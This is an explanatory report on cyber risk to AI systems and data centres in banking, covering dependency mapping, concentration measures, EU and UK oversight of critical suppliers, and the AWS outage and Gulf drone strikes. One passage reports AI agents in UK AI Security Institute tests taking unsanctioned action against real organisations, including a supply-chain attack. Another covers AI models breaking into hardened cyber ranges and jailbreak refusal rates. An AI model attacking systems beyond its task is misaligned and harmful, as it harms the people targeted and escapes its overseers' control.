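# Cyberattacks on AI systems and data centres, and resilience planning in financial institutions

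## AI systems in banks, where they run and how an attack on them spreads

Banks, insurers, payment systems and securities markets use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect fraud, check compliance, manage risk and answer customers. Much of this AI runs on models that other companies supply, in data centres that other companies operate. A cyberattack may target the model, its data, the machines that run it or the buildings that house them, and the financial firm may own none of these. Resilience planning means deciding beforehand how a firm's services will continue or resume when an attack or a breakdown gets past its defences.

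Supervisors and firms both treat the matter as urgent. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) records 38 cyber incidents reported by UK firms to the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years. In a Bank of England survey, 88% of respondents expected the hacking abilities of the newest AI models to have a moderate to high impact on their risk within two years.

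### One card payment, layer by layer

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the bank that issued it has about a second to approve or decline the payment. In that time, the bank's payment application sends the amount, merchant, place and device to a fraud model, which returns a score for how suspicious the payment looks. The core of the model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and running the trained model is called inference. The fraud model is usually small and built only for scoring payments. A large language model from an AI provider (a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that supplies a model or access to one) is more often used afterwards, to summarise for investigators a payment that was stopped because of its score.

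| Layer | Its part in the payment | Who usually owns and runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment application | Receives the request, obtains a score, approves or declines | The bank, or a card processor working for it |
| Model and weights | Turn the payment's details into a score | The bank, a fraud-software vendor or an AI provider |
| Inference server | Software that loads the weights and answers requests | Whoever hosts the model, often using open-source code |
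| Accelerator chips | Do the arithmetic for larger models; small ones can run on ordinary processors | The cloud company, which buys them from a few chipmakers |
| Data stores | Hold the card's past payments and the training data | The bank controls the data; a cloud company often runs the storage |
| Control plane | Software that starts, stops and configures everything above | The cloud company; the bank's administrators hold accounts in it |
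| Building | Houses the machines | The cloud company, or a landlord that leases it space |
| Power and cooling | Keep the machines running | The building's operator, with the local grid and water supply |

Banks differ in which layers of an AI system they run themselves. A bank with its own data centre may run nearly all of them. A bank that calls an AI provider's model over the internet relies on the provider for the model and every layer beneath it. The provider may in turn rent its machines from a cloud company with which the bank has no contract for that service.

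Cloud companies group their data centres into geographic regions and divide each region into availability zones with separate power and cooling. Running the fraud service in two zones protects it against a fire in one building, but helps much less against an intruder in the control plane, because that software usually operates across all the zones of a region.

### Three kinds of failure

Security specialists classify the harm from an attack as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. The fraud service loses confidentiality when an intruder copies customers' payment histories or the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model in private and try out variations of a stolen-card payment until it scores one as harmless.

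Integrity means that data and software are as their owner intended. An attacker who can write to the data store might give a fraudulent merchant a long, clean history. The model would then work as designed and let the payments through. This failure is often the hardest of the three to notice. Staff see an outage within minutes, but they may discover a false score only when cardholders dispute the charges.

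Availability means that a service works when someone needs it. If the inference server stops, the payment application has to decline payments and leave customers unable to pay, approve payments without screening them, or fall back on a short list of fixed rules. UK regulators would normally consider card payments an important business service, which is one whose interruption would seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. The bank should therefore choose among these options in its resilience plan, before an outage happens.

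### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

All these examples are attacks on an AI system. In an attack with AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool, and the target can be anything, including a payments ledger with no AI in it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes between the two in its assessment of the threat up to 2027. It judges that AI-enabled tools will very probably enable more states and private groups to break into systems, and that building AI into national infrastructure almost certainly gives attackers more targets.

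The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyber operations, though the analyses it cites come from AI companies. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike attributed a hack on South Korean banks to someone, probably in China, who had used two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and an agent built by a Chinese developer, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The story also mentions the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which involved rogue agents developed by OpenAI.

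The first of those targets was a group of banks and the second was an AI supplier, and planners have to allow for attacks on both. A bank could defend its own network perfectly and still lose its fraud screening if an AI-driven attacker took over an administrator's account at the company that hosts the model. A customer paying in a shop could not tell whether the attack had hit the bank or its supplier.

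### Who attacks

Criminals seeking money can hold the fraud service to ransom or stop it from detecting fraud while they use stolen cards. Insiders start with legitimate access but, as the table suggests, need not work for the bank. An engineer at the fraud-software vendor or a maintenance contractor in the data centre may have more control over the service than most bank employees, and the bank itself may never vet them.

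States spy, steal and disrupt, and can also use force, as in the strikes on data centres in the Gulf. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, attributed three-quarters of a year's cyberattacks on UK critical national infrastructure to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Critical national infrastructure includes hospitals, electricity and water as well as finance, so the share for banks alone may be quite different.

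In the newest class of attack, no human decides to attack. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using software tools, and some agents have attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim by tampering with something the victim gets from a supplier. In simulations, AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often than the company's earlier models. A bank that gives agents access to its systems therefore has a possible source of attack that checks on staff would not detect.

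### What current models can do alone

AISI measures AI models' offensive skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network, with a set chain of 32 steps. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with results from a much harder range that has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

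Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design of Zero Energy, which has three separate groups of Windows systems (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection and no login. Without any hints about how to do it, the model had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems.

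Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

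Several features of the test made the task easier than attacking a real bank. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections for stored credentials. A router error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break in to reach. Nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, whereas a large bank has a security operations centre, a team that does this around the clock. An attack lasting fifteen hours would give that team a long time to notice it.

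Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. He called it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

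*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top tier.

Safeguards limit most would-be users' access to these abilities. OpenAI reported that Astra declines 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. Astra therefore still fails to decline about one attempt in twelve. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no provider can refuse their requests. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they trail the best closed ones by four to six months. That forecast is plausible but uncertain. When AISI measured a similar gap earlier in 2026, it warned that the figure could not predict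 whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. The exact month hardly matters for a plan meant to last two or three years, and Haigh's advice to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date seems sound.

### Why scale matters more than novelty

Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) examine when a failure at one bank, such as losing its fraud screening for a day, becomes a problem for the whole financial system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff note that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in June, they argue that the danger comes more from the scale at which AI can repeat known attacks than from new kinds of attack.

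Financial firms use the same operating systems, cloud services, open-source libraries and payment networks, so a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) in one common component exists at hundreds of firms. Attackers used to need scarce expertise and time to turn a flaw into a working attack, and more of both to repeat it elsewhere. This delay gave defenders time to install the supplier's patch. AI removes much of the delay, so attackers can exploit the same flaw at many firms within a few days. The disruption can then spread from the firms' operations to markets and public confidence.

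Adrian and colleagues distinguish between banks that use the same software and banks that rely on the same supplier. If fifty banks each run their own copy of the same inference software, an attacker has to attack fifty times, which AI makes easy. If all fifty rent the service from one cloud company, one attack is enough. The second case is concentration risk, the danger that many firms fail together because they depend on the same supplier, site or software, and such a failure can happen without an attack. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank drew the same lesson in November 2026 from recent outages in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

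AI also helps defenders find flaws and sort alarms, which might cancel out the attackers' gain. Adrian and colleagues accept that it has become indispensable to defence but doubt that it will fully offset the risk, because many firms lack the data, integration and oversight to use it well. A stronger objection to their case is that no AI-driven attack has yet produced the system-wide event they describe. Their examples of disruption spilling into core markets were both technical failures: the 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's settlement system. The mechanism they describe is still convincing, and these failures show that its last step, the spread of disruption into core markets, can happen.

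Zero Energy, six months later, complicates the other half of the claim. The models in it did original security research and devised seemingly new techniques as they went. But they were trying to get an administrator's password, as intruders have for decades, and the controls that the IMF note recommends would apply to them too. Those controls limit lateral movement, an intruder's progress from one system to the next, and so reduce the blast radius, the total damage that one breach can do. For the fraud service, this might mean that no account used for the bank's email can also change the model.

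The note's figures on speed need more care. It cites CrowdStrike for an 89% rise in activity by AI-enabled attackers between 2024 and 2025, and for an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes, which is how long an intruder takes to start spreading to other systems on a network. CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders, draws its data from attacks that its own products and staff detect, and decides which attackers count as AI-enabled.

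The note uses data from the tracking site Zerodayclock.com to measure time to exploitation, the gap between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack. In these data, the gap has fallen markedly since 2018, and the share of zero-days, flaws that attackers use on or before the day of publication, has risen sharply. Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has exploited. If the site groups flaws by year of publication, part of the fall is also an artefact, because a flaw published this spring cannot yet have a two-year gap.

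Official assessments are similar but less precise. The NCSC had already judged in 2025 that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation was down to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure*. It now advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours. A bank can try to do that for its own payment application, but it has to wait for suppliers to fix the layers they run. Adrian and colleagues warn that firms and authorities may have only a partial view of where those dependencies are concentrated.

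## Listing what a bank depends on and measuring concentration

A bank can improve that partial view, at least for its own services, by mapping what each service depends on. The map starts from services because a list of suppliers, which may contain thousands of names at a large bank, does not show which supplier's failure could stop card payments.

### From the service down to the building

Staff first list the important business services in terms a customer would recognise, such as paying by card, withdrawing cash or claiming on a policy. A fraud model goes under card payments, and also under bank transfers if it screens those, rather than on the list as a separate service.

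They then trace each service to its models, data stores, clouds, regions and buildings. Following one real payment from the tap to the approval works better than asking each department what it uses, because people forget components that never break. Invoices and network logs help too, since the logs show which outside addresses the bank's software calls. For card-fraud screening, an invented result might look like this:

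| Component | What the bank finds | Supplier's own supplier | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | Licensed from a software vendor | An AI provider, for the written explanations of each score | Months, mostly for retesting |
| Inference server | Run by the vendor in two zones of cloud X's Dublin region | Cloud X | Weeks to months |
| Card histories | Stored in cloud X's London region | Cloud X | Months |
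| Administrators' accounts | Held in cloud X's control plane | Partly run from another region | Only by leaving cloud X |
| Building | A leased hall near Dublin | The landlord and the local grid | Outside the bank's control |

The third column is the hardest to fill, because the bank has no contract with most of the companies in it and has to ask its vendors. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests what to ask about: open-source libraries, outside programming interfaces, cloud providers, the internet's address system and outsourced security teams. Attackers can use AI to map the same dependencies and find a single point of failure, so a bank that skips this step may know less about its weak points than they do. The bank can stop tracing dependencies at the level where a failure would no longer interrupt the service.

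Last, staff judge how replaceable each supplier is and how long the replacement would take, because moving to an equivalent service may take half a year even when several companies sell one. In a survey by the hosting company Leaseweb, only 11% of organisations could leave their largest cloud or infrastructure provider within three weeks, according to ITPro's *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider*. In the UK, 59% said that it would take more than three months. Leaseweb competes with the large clouds and surveyed businesses in general, so banks' figures may differ, but even a much faster switch would not help a service that has to answer within a second.

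The time a bank needs to replace a language model usually depends on how long it takes to check that the new model gives acceptable answers to the old instructions. Replacement can look easier than it is because a programmer may need only an afternoon to redirect requests to another provider.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how a careful map of a bank's dependencies can still be wrong. On 20 October 2025, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. In the United States, the payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also had problems. The fault was in AWS's northern Virginia region, and no attacker was involved.

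Amazon's post-event summary traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database service that many customers use and that AWS also uses to run other parts of its cloud. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Two copies of an automated program were updating DynamoDB's DNS entry at once. The slower copy overwrote the new addresses with an old set, which a clean-up routine then deleted. This left the entry blank, so software could not find DynamoDB even though it was still running, and the automation could not repair the entry.

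Engineers restored the address by hand, and the database errors ended after just under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual machines, which depended on DynamoDB, had built up a backlog it could not clear, and faults in distributing network traffic followed. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 7.48 am to 10.20 pm British time. A bank's interruption could be much shorter, depending on which AWS functions it needed.

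A map that listed only where each application ran would have missed two kinds of dependency. A firm with software in several zones in Virginia would have looked well protected, although the software in every zone relied on the same regional address. A firm whose software and data were all in London might still have depended on Virginia, because AWS runs the control plane for some worldwide functions there. During the outage, AWS warned of problems with changes to users' permissions and with database tables copied between regions.

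Amazon's summary names no customers, so it does not show how the disruption in Virginia reached the British banks. One of the banks' suppliers may have been running there. Either way, the remedy is to ask where each component runs, what it needs in order to start, let staff log in and grow when demand rises, and where those things run.

### What the EU's register records

Financial firms in the EU already have to record some of these dependencies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of information on their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). A 2024 European Commission regulation sets out the templates. For each contract, the firm enters the provider's legal identity, the type of service, the dates and notice periods, and the countries where the provider stores and processes data. The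 firm also records which business functions the contract supports and, for each function, how long restoration may take (the recovery time) and how much recent data may be lost (the recovery point).

A firm must enter more detail in the register for services that support critical or important functions, DORA's rough equivalent of important business services. It grades how hard the provider is to replace, on a four-step scale from easy to impossible. It also states whether it has an exit plan and when it last audited the provider, and lists the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service.

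These templates suit a conventional outsourcing contract better than an AI system. The standard list of service types includes software licences, data and three kinds of cloud service, but has no entry for AI, so a bank may record a language model under the same heading as its payroll software. The templates have no field for the model's name or version. An open-weight model that the bank downloads and runs itself may not appear at all, because the bank has no contract for it. The templates also record location coarsely. In October 2025, an accurate register would have shown that a service was in the United States, but not whether it was in Virginia or Oregon.

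A bank can fill these gaps with its own inventory. In July 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities encouraged firms to keep continuously updated inventories that include AI components as well as infrastructure, applications and data. Some entries will stay blank for reasons beyond the bank's control. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group of public and private experts that advises on AI in finance, describe firms' limited visibility of how models are designed, when providers update them and how their performance changes. Recording the blanks is still useful because the bank can then ask for the missing information when the contract comes up for renewal.

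### Putting a number on concentration

Once a bank has mapped its suppliers, it can measure how far its services depend on the same ones. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists also use to judge market competition. The bank works out each supplier's share of its services, squares the shares and adds them up. The result is 1 if one supplier supports every service, and approaches 0 as the services are spread evenly over more suppliers.

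Suppose that ten services use three AI providers, and that the providers run their models on two clouds:

| AI provider | Services on cloud X | Services on cloud Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

For the AI providers, the index is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. For the clouds, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized suppliers that would produce the same figure, which is about 2.2 for the AI providers and 1.5 for the clouds. Using several AI providers spreads the bank's dependence on any one of them but hides its reliance on a shared cloud. If cloud X failed, eight services would stop, including two of the three that use provider B. A plan to move provider A's customers to provider B would then work only if B had enough capacity on cloud Y.

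The index gives all services equal weight. Suppose one of the two services on cloud Y is card-fraud screening, and the bank gives it half the total weight and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The hosting index then falls to 0.51, which looks like an improvement, but Y is now the more dangerous host.

A low concentration index does not always mean a low risk either. If a bank gets ten services from ten suppliers, the index is 0.10 and no single supplier's failure can stop more than one service. But the bank has ten companies to vet, and if each independently had a 1% chance of a serious outage in a year, the chance of at least one outage would be nearly 10%. The index also leaves out how long it would take to replace each supplier and whether two suppliers would fail together because they use the same software or building. A bank with a low index may also have chosen the same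 suppliers as every other bank, which is what worries the authorities.

### How much the industry relies on a few suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in UK finance on 26 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of models over the internet accounted for 54%. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three providers' shares were 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data.

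| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top three cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers | 44% | 54% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI systems | 35% | 53% |

The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 full responses out of 196. Shares of relationships also don't measure shares of work, since a firm that tries out a model for one team and a firm that runs its fraud screening on it may each report one relationship. Even if the three clouds had equal shares of the 79%, the index across the industry would be at least 0.21. For models, the minimum is 0.10.

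High-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm, made up about 7% of all the AI systems reported, down from 16% in 2024, though their number rose. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that more than half of them now come from outside suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin, ten firms accounted for 62% of all high-materiality systems, so a failure at one supplier could affect several of the heaviest users at once.

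While 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built, only 24% did so for AI they had bought, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Lewis Silkin adds that firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but that only a minority had tested their exit plans. Most firms are therefore only estimating how long a replacement would take.

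### Suppliers under direct oversight

No bank can see how many others depend on its suppliers, and few are large enough to make a cloud company change how it works. The EU and the UK have both responded by letting financial authorities directly oversee the most important suppliers, known as critical ICT third-party providers in EU law and critical third parties in UK law.

In the EU, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which ICT providers are critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected firms' registers of information and then assessed each provider with national supervisors. They notified the providers they considered critical and let them object before the final decision. DORA's criteria are the effect that a large failure at the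 provider would have on financial services, the importance of the firms that rely on it, their reliance on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

The EU's first list of critical ICT third-party providers, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. The list also includes two large data centre operators, Equinix and Digital Realty's European business, so EU oversight covers companies that rent out data centre space as well as cloud providers. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

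One of the three authorities leads oversight of each company. It can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations, and it can fine a company that withholds information or obstructs an inspection. A company may reject a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would be drastic for a cloud service, because most of the firms using it could not leave within months.

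The UK regime took longer to start. Parliament created the powers in 2023, but the Treasury first used them to designate companies only in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight from 13 July. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Selling AI models is not the main business of any of the nine.

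UK regulators can set binding rules for these companies and enforce them. The rules cover governance, cyber resilience, changes to services and incidents. They also require each company to map the resources behind its critical services, which should eventually help banks with the third column of their own maps. But the oversight covers only the services that the regulators consider systemic, and the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

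### Whether to include AI providers

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). By April its chair, Meg Hillier, was complaining of "apparent inertia" at the Treasury (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime*, 2026).

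The main argument for doing so is that banks cannot get the information they need on their own. An AI provider can change a model overnight for all its customers, and a bank that relies on the vendor's assurances may learn of the change from its own errors. A regulator could require notice and testing for the whole sector at once. Competition may not solve the problem. The Bank of England's expert group on AI expects the technology to spread faster than its suppliers become easy to replace, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England*. The group includes staff of Amazon and Microsoft, so its view is unlikely to stem from hostility to large suppliers.

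However, a widely used supplier is not necessarily critical. Most of the AI agents that UK firms use only advise people, and 2% of respondents to the 2026 survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy. If a language model that summarises fraud cases fails, investigators work more slowly, but customers can still make payments. The leading models also change quickly, while designation takes months and supervisory work takes longer, so a provider that looks indispensable this year may have lost its customers by the time the first examination ends. Oversight could also make banks complacent if they mistook designation for an endorsement, although the FCA stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation.

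Oversight of cloud companies partly covers banks' use of AI, since many banks obtain models through AWS, Google or Microsoft. But while a cloud company can keep a rented model running, it may have no control over a faulty update from the company that trained it. The EU authorities have asked the critical providers they oversee how they manage the risks from advanced AI, and plan to take those risks into account in their 2027 examinations. This still leaves out an AI provider that sells directly to banks.

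The case for immediate designation depends on how many important business services would stop if one AI provider failed, which the surveys do not measure. If only a few would stop, designation would add cost for little gain. But outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53% in two years, which suggests that the number may not stay small, and the authorities could start collecting this data now. In the EU, this would mean adding the model and its provider to the register. Designation there begins with the registers, so an AI provider that banks reach mainly through other vendors can look less important than it is.

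## Attacks on data centre buildings, power, cooling and management hardware

A bank's dependency map ends with data centre buildings, which can fail in ways that no software setting prevents. Servers need power and cooling, and an attacker who interrupts either can stop every service in the building, including those of firms the attacker was not targeting.

### How a data centre stays up

Electricity normally comes from the grid and passes through a battery system called an uninterruptible power supply. When the grid fails, the batteries power the servers while diesel generators start, which usually takes less than a minute. Operators commonly keep enough diesel on site to run the generators for one to three days and arrange deliveries in case they need more.

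Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. In a conventional hall, fans draw cool air through the servers, and the warmed air then passes over coils filled with chilled water. Pumps carry the water to chillers, large refrigeration machines that release the heat outdoors. A building-control system, made up of small computers wired to sensors, valves and motors, runs the process and shows staff the temperatures.

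The time that staff have to react depends on what fails. The figures below are typical, and individual sites differ widely.

| What fails | What takes over | How long servers keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Batteries, then generators | Days, or longer with fuel deliveries |
| Grid and generators | Batteries | About 5 to 15 minutes |
| Grid and batteries | Nothing until the generators start | A small fraction of a second |
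| Chillers, in an air-cooled hall | Cold water and air already in the building | Several minutes, sometimes longer |
| Coolant pumps, in a liquid-cooled hall | Spare pumps, if they work | Seconds to a minute or so |
| Building-control system | Last settings, then staff working by hand | Hours or more, unless an intruder sends harmful commands |

Staff have less time to respond to a loss of cooling than to a loss of power. Batteries keep the servers running and producing heat during an outage, but they usually do not power the chillers, which may need several minutes to restart after the generators take over.

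As a rough calculation, suppose cooling fails in a hall with 4,000 cubic metres of air and servers drawing 1 megawatt. The air weighs about 4,800 kg, and warming it by one degree takes 4.8 megajoules, which the servers give off in 4.8 seconds. If the air absorbed all the heat, the hall would be 10 degrees warmer in 48 seconds. In practice, the racks, the walls and the water in the pipes absorb much of it, so the same rise takes minutes. The servers then slow down and eventually switch themselves off to avoid damage.

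### Dense AI halls

A rack of ordinary servers may draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of recent AI accelerators can draw more than 100. Air cannot easily remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips.

Liquid carries heat well, but a liquid-cooled rack holds too little to absorb its heat for long. If a 100-kilowatt rack had 50 litres of water in circulation and the building's cooling system stopped removing the heat, the water would warm by 1°C about every two seconds. If the pumps stopped too, the chips would overheat sooner, because only the liquid already in the cold plates would cool them. Operators therefore often connect the pumps to backup batteries, and some add tanks of cold water. A 10,000-litre tank could absorb the heat of ten such racks for about seven minutes before it warmed by 10°C.

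Many liquid-cooled racks also need cold air for their other components, so they depend on two cooling systems. For a bank, this mostly affects language models, since a small fraud model can stay in a conventional hall, where staff have more time to respond if cooling fails.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for a US and Israeli military campaign. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

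Accounts of the timing differ. Tom's Hardware dates all three strikes to Sunday 1 March, and Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, calls them simultaneous. AWS's own updates, preserved in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), are a better guide, and MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main ones in local time. At about 4.30 pm on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the UAE region's three availability zones and started a fire. A second zone began to fail at around 10 am the next day. The Bahrain site was also without power on 2 March (IsDown, 2026). AWS did not publish the hour of each impact, so only the first can be dated to 1 March with certainty.

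At the first site, the fire service shut off the mains power and the generators while it fought the fire, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power. Batteries and generators protect against a grid failure, but they do not help when firefighters need all power to the building cut. AWS later reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from the firefighting. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* adds, second-hand from internal reporting, that one site lost 14 racks of servers and that the cooling also failed.

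For the first day and a half, AWS's public updates described a "localized power issue". In the early hours of 3 March, Gulf time, the company first said that drones had directly struck its buildings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A bank that waited for AWS to explain the outage would have lost much of the time it had to move its systems elsewhere.

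Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment. If the Guards' explanation is true, a bank can lose its servers because of another customer in the same building. Banks may also be targets themselves. Iran threatened US and Israeli economic interests in the Gulf that month, including banks, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*.

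### Which financial firms lost service

Lists of the affected banks vary, partly because they combine banks whose apps failed with banks whose phone lines were slow. The firms' own statements are more precise. Two reports by Khan, *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (2026) and *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026), include the banks' statements. For the smaller firms, Adevărul's *Atacurile cu drone paralizează serviciile bancare din Emirate* relays reporting by CNBC.

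| Firm | What customers lost | Cause the firm gave |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) | Mobile app and contact centre, for 48 hours | A "region-wide IT disruption" |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | Digital banking, intermittently | None |
| Emirates NBD | Phone banking, with delays on WhatsApp | None beyond "intermittent disruptions" |
| Emirates Islamic | Phone banking | None |
| Sarwa (investment app) | Access to the app | AWS |
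| Alaan (payments) | Mobile and web apps | AWS, in a message it later withdrew |
| Hubpay (payments) | Some logins | None |

ADCB customers could still use the bank's website, branches, cash machines and WhatsApp service, and its corporate platforms kept working. But the app and the contact centre failed at the same time, so customers could not phone the contact centre about the app outage.

At least some of the four banks' disruptions were likely connected to the AWS outage, although none of the banks publicly blamed AWS and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* called the connection unclear. Reuters named ADCB, Emirates Islamic and First Abu Dhabi Bank among the AWS customers affected, according to Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*. ADCB's outage also began on Monday 2 March,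 the day the second zone failed, which fits a service built to survive the loss of one zone. The evidence is weakest for Emirates NBD, which acknowledged only delays and fixed its phone service by Tuesday.

EnterpriseAM reported that the smaller firms Alaan, Sarwa and Hubpay were working again while ADCB's app was still down, in some cases after moving to AWS sites in Europe, the United States or Asia. A large bank has more to move and stricter rules about where its data may go. EnterpriseAM had also moved its own website, and had to restore missing data by hand from its office systems.

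On 5 March, a day after ADCB restored its app, the UAE's central bank said that banks were operating normally (The National, 2026). Bahrain's central bank gave a similar assurance on 11 March in *Bahrain's Banking and Financial Sector Continues to Operate Normally* (Central Bank of Bahrain, 2026). Both had good reason to calm the public in wartime, and planners cannot learn from either statement how the banks that used AWS had fared.

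### Later strikes and permanent loss

Drone activity disrupted the AWS region in Bahrain again on about 23 March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. At the start of April, an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there, according to a Financial Times source cited by Pattanaik (2026) in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. A second zone failed that month and took the whole region offline.

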